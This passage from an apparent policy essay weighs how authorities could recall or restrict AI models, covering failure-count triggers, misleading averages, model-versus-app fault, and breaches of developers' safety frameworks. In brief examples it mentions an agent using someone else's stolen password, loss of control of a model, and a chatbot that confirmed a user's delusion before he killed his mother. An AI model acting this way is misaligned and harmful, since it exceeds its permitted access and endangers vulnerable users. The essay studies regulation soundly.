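The U.S. House of Representatives bill would still let officials learn about some of the lapses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident developers must report don't require any harm. One of the three is loss of control of a model, which the bill doesn't define. If an agent's use of someone else's password counts as loss of control, the developer might have to report thousands of incidents that the Secretary could do nothing about under section 8.

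Ramakrishnan's work on negligence suggests how an authority could make its case without explaining what happens inside the model. He would let a jury infer that the developer was careless if the model's behaviour, such as using a stolen password, closely resembles a crime or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect. As with a broken wheel, the behaviour is enough to show that something is wrong. One lapse would be enough to open an investigation, but to choose a suitable measure the authority would still need to know how often the behaviour occurs and how much damage it does.

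If a recall depends on the total number of failures, an agent with a hundred times as many customers as another would reach the limit first, even if both have the same failure rate and each customer faces the same risk. Supporters of this trigger can argue that an authority protects the public as a whole and should deal with the larger danger first. But customers of the smaller company need protection too, so a law should set limits on both failures per use and total failures.

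### When averages mislead

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses works well if the failures are all about equally bad, but it can be very misleading if one failure is far worse than the rest. Suppose 99,999 out of every 100,000 lapses cost $10 and the remaining one costs $1 billion. The true average is about $10,010 per lapse. An investigator who examines 1,000 lapses has a 99 per cent chance of missing the expensive one, in which case they would calculate an average of $10.

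An average can also hide differences between models. Suppose one model causes ten fatal accidents a year, each killing one person. Another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. Both cause ten deaths a year on average. After ten years, the first model will have killed about 100 people, while the second will almost certainly have caused no deaths. An authority that relies on past incidents would act against the first and see no reason to examine the second.

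The EU matrix and section 8 lead to opposite results for these two models. If both stay in use for two years and the authority treats each as one product, the matrix rates the first as a serious risk because a death is practically certain. It rates the second, which has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, as a high risk but not a serious one. Section 8 can't apply to the first model because no single incident is large enough, but it could apply to the second if the Secretary considers such a small chance material.

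The second model warrants stricter treatment than its average suggests. Ordinary accidents give the developer and the authority a chance to learn and make repairs, but a catastrophe may be the first warning anyone gets. It could also kill a million people, and no company could compensate the families of that many victims.

The opposite danger is that an official could justify almost any recall by imagining a terrible enough outcome. A one in a trillion chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to less than a hundredth of a death on average, but nobody can measure such a probability, and an official could put it a million times higher. The EU's harm scenarios offer some protection against this. An authority should have to describe each step from the model to the catastrophe and produce evidence for the most important steps, such as a test in which the model gave useful help. For the largest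 harms, it could accept a low probability as long as the estimate had some basis.

### Is it the model or the product around it?

The companion app poses a different kind of problem because most people who use the underlying model are in no danger. Ramakrishnan cites a lawsuit against OpenAI that alleges something similar. As he describes it, a chatbot confirmed a user's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and the user then killed her.

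An investigator could locate the fault by changing one component at a time. If another model behaves just as badly under the start-up's instructions, the app is at fault. If the original model also confirms delusions in other apps, or with neutral instructions, the model is at fault. The model's tendency to agree may also be harmless until the app strengthens it, in which case both companies have contributed to the problem and either could fix it.

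The legal proposals assign responsibility differently. In Ramakrishnan's example, a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He would hold the developer liable only if the developer had reason to expect carelessness. A developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything its customers will do. Courts have been similarly reluctant to blame makers of sound components for faults in someone else's finished product.

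Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, by contrast, the developer counts as the manufacturer by default. To rebut this, the developer must prove that someone else substantially changed the model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Routine retraining and instructions to the model don't count as substantial changes, so the developer couldn't avoid liability by pointing to the start-up's instructions, though the start-up could be liable too.

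The Institute's rule makes sense for compensation, because developers know more about their models than small customers do and often have more money. For a recall, it matters more who can stop the harm. The start-up can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, and if it refuses, the developer can cut off its access. An authority should be able to order either company to act without first deciding who was to blame.

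The companion app would produce these results under the four tests:

- *Vehicle defect.* Judge Leventhal's example of police cars and family cars supports an order limited to the app, if the harm comes from that distinct use.
- *Serious risk.* An authority could assess the danger to users with psychosis separately and require warnings or conditions, or have the app withdrawn if nothing milder would work.
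- *AI Act.* The rules for systems are the obvious choice for the app. Article 93 becomes relevant if the same behaviour appears in many products built on the model.
- *Section 8.* One attack on one person is far below the threshold, and so are many separate attacks.

A restriction is usually better than a recall if the danger is confined to a use that the developer can identify and block. Blocking the companion app protects its users and leaves the model available to hospitals, schools and programmers. If twenty companion apps have the same problem, the authority could restrict all companion uses of the model until the developer has retrained it.

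Restrictions by type of user are harder to enforce. For example, the developer doesn't know which users have psychosis and probably shouldn't ask everyone for medical records. An order to exclude those users could force the developer to shut down the service for everyone, as happened with Anthropic's models in June. The authority should instead order a change in how the model behaves towards everyone. If the model stops confirming obvious delusions, it becomes safer for users with psychosis, and other users lose almost nothing.

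Sometimes the change does make the model less useful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of training an open model so that criminals can't use it to cause a pandemic, which also limits its value for legitimate biological research. Researchers would prefer the unrestricted version, but the people at risk from a pandemic include many who will never use the model. An authority that considered only what customers expect would give these people too little weight.

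### Breach of the developer's own safety framework

All the triggers so far require an authority to judge how dangerous a model is. It would be easier to check whether the developer has kept its own promises. Many leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them.

The U.S. House bill would make such a framework compulsory for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to follow it and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. But a breach alone isn't a ground for suspending a model under section 8.

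Suppose the biology assistant's developer had promised not to release such a model until outside experts had attacked its safeguards for 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the developer released it after only 100 hours of testing, the authority could prove the breach from emails and time sheets, without estimating how many people might die, and could act before anyone was hurt. The developer would have little basis for complaining that the rule was vague or technically impossible, since it had written the rule itself.

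*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts may use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. But following common practice isn't always enough. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo the owner's customers lost. By the same reasoning, following a weak framework shouldn't protect a developer from a recall.

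The main weakness of this trigger is that it rewards developers for promising little. A company that promises 500 hours of testing and completes 400 would be in breach, while a competitor that promises 50 and completes them would not, even though the competitor's model may be more dangerous. A developer could also weaken its framework just before a release, and under the House bill it would have up to 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. The bill's minimum requirements for frameworks would help only if the government made them specific and kept them up to date.

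The trigger could also discourage research. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look for risks or disclose what they find, and the threat of a recall would do the same. A company might leave a useful test out of its framework because every test it promises is another commitment it could breach.

Some breaches have little to do with danger. A developer that publishes a report two days late has broken its promise, but taking its model offline wouldn't make anyone safer. A model can also be dangerous without any breach if whoever wrote the framework didn't anticipate the hazard. The House bill's frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, so they probably wouldn't cover the companion app and might not cover the cloud agent's many medium-sized losses.

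A breach would work better as a reason to shift the burden of proof. If a developer skipped a test or safeguard that its framework required for a particular danger, the authority could presume that the model's protection against that danger was inadequate. It could then restrict the relevant use until the developer completed the test or showed that the model was safe without it. EU authorities already make a similar presumption when a product fails a safety test. To recall the model completely, the authority would still have to show that the danger was serious and that a restriction wouldn't be enough.
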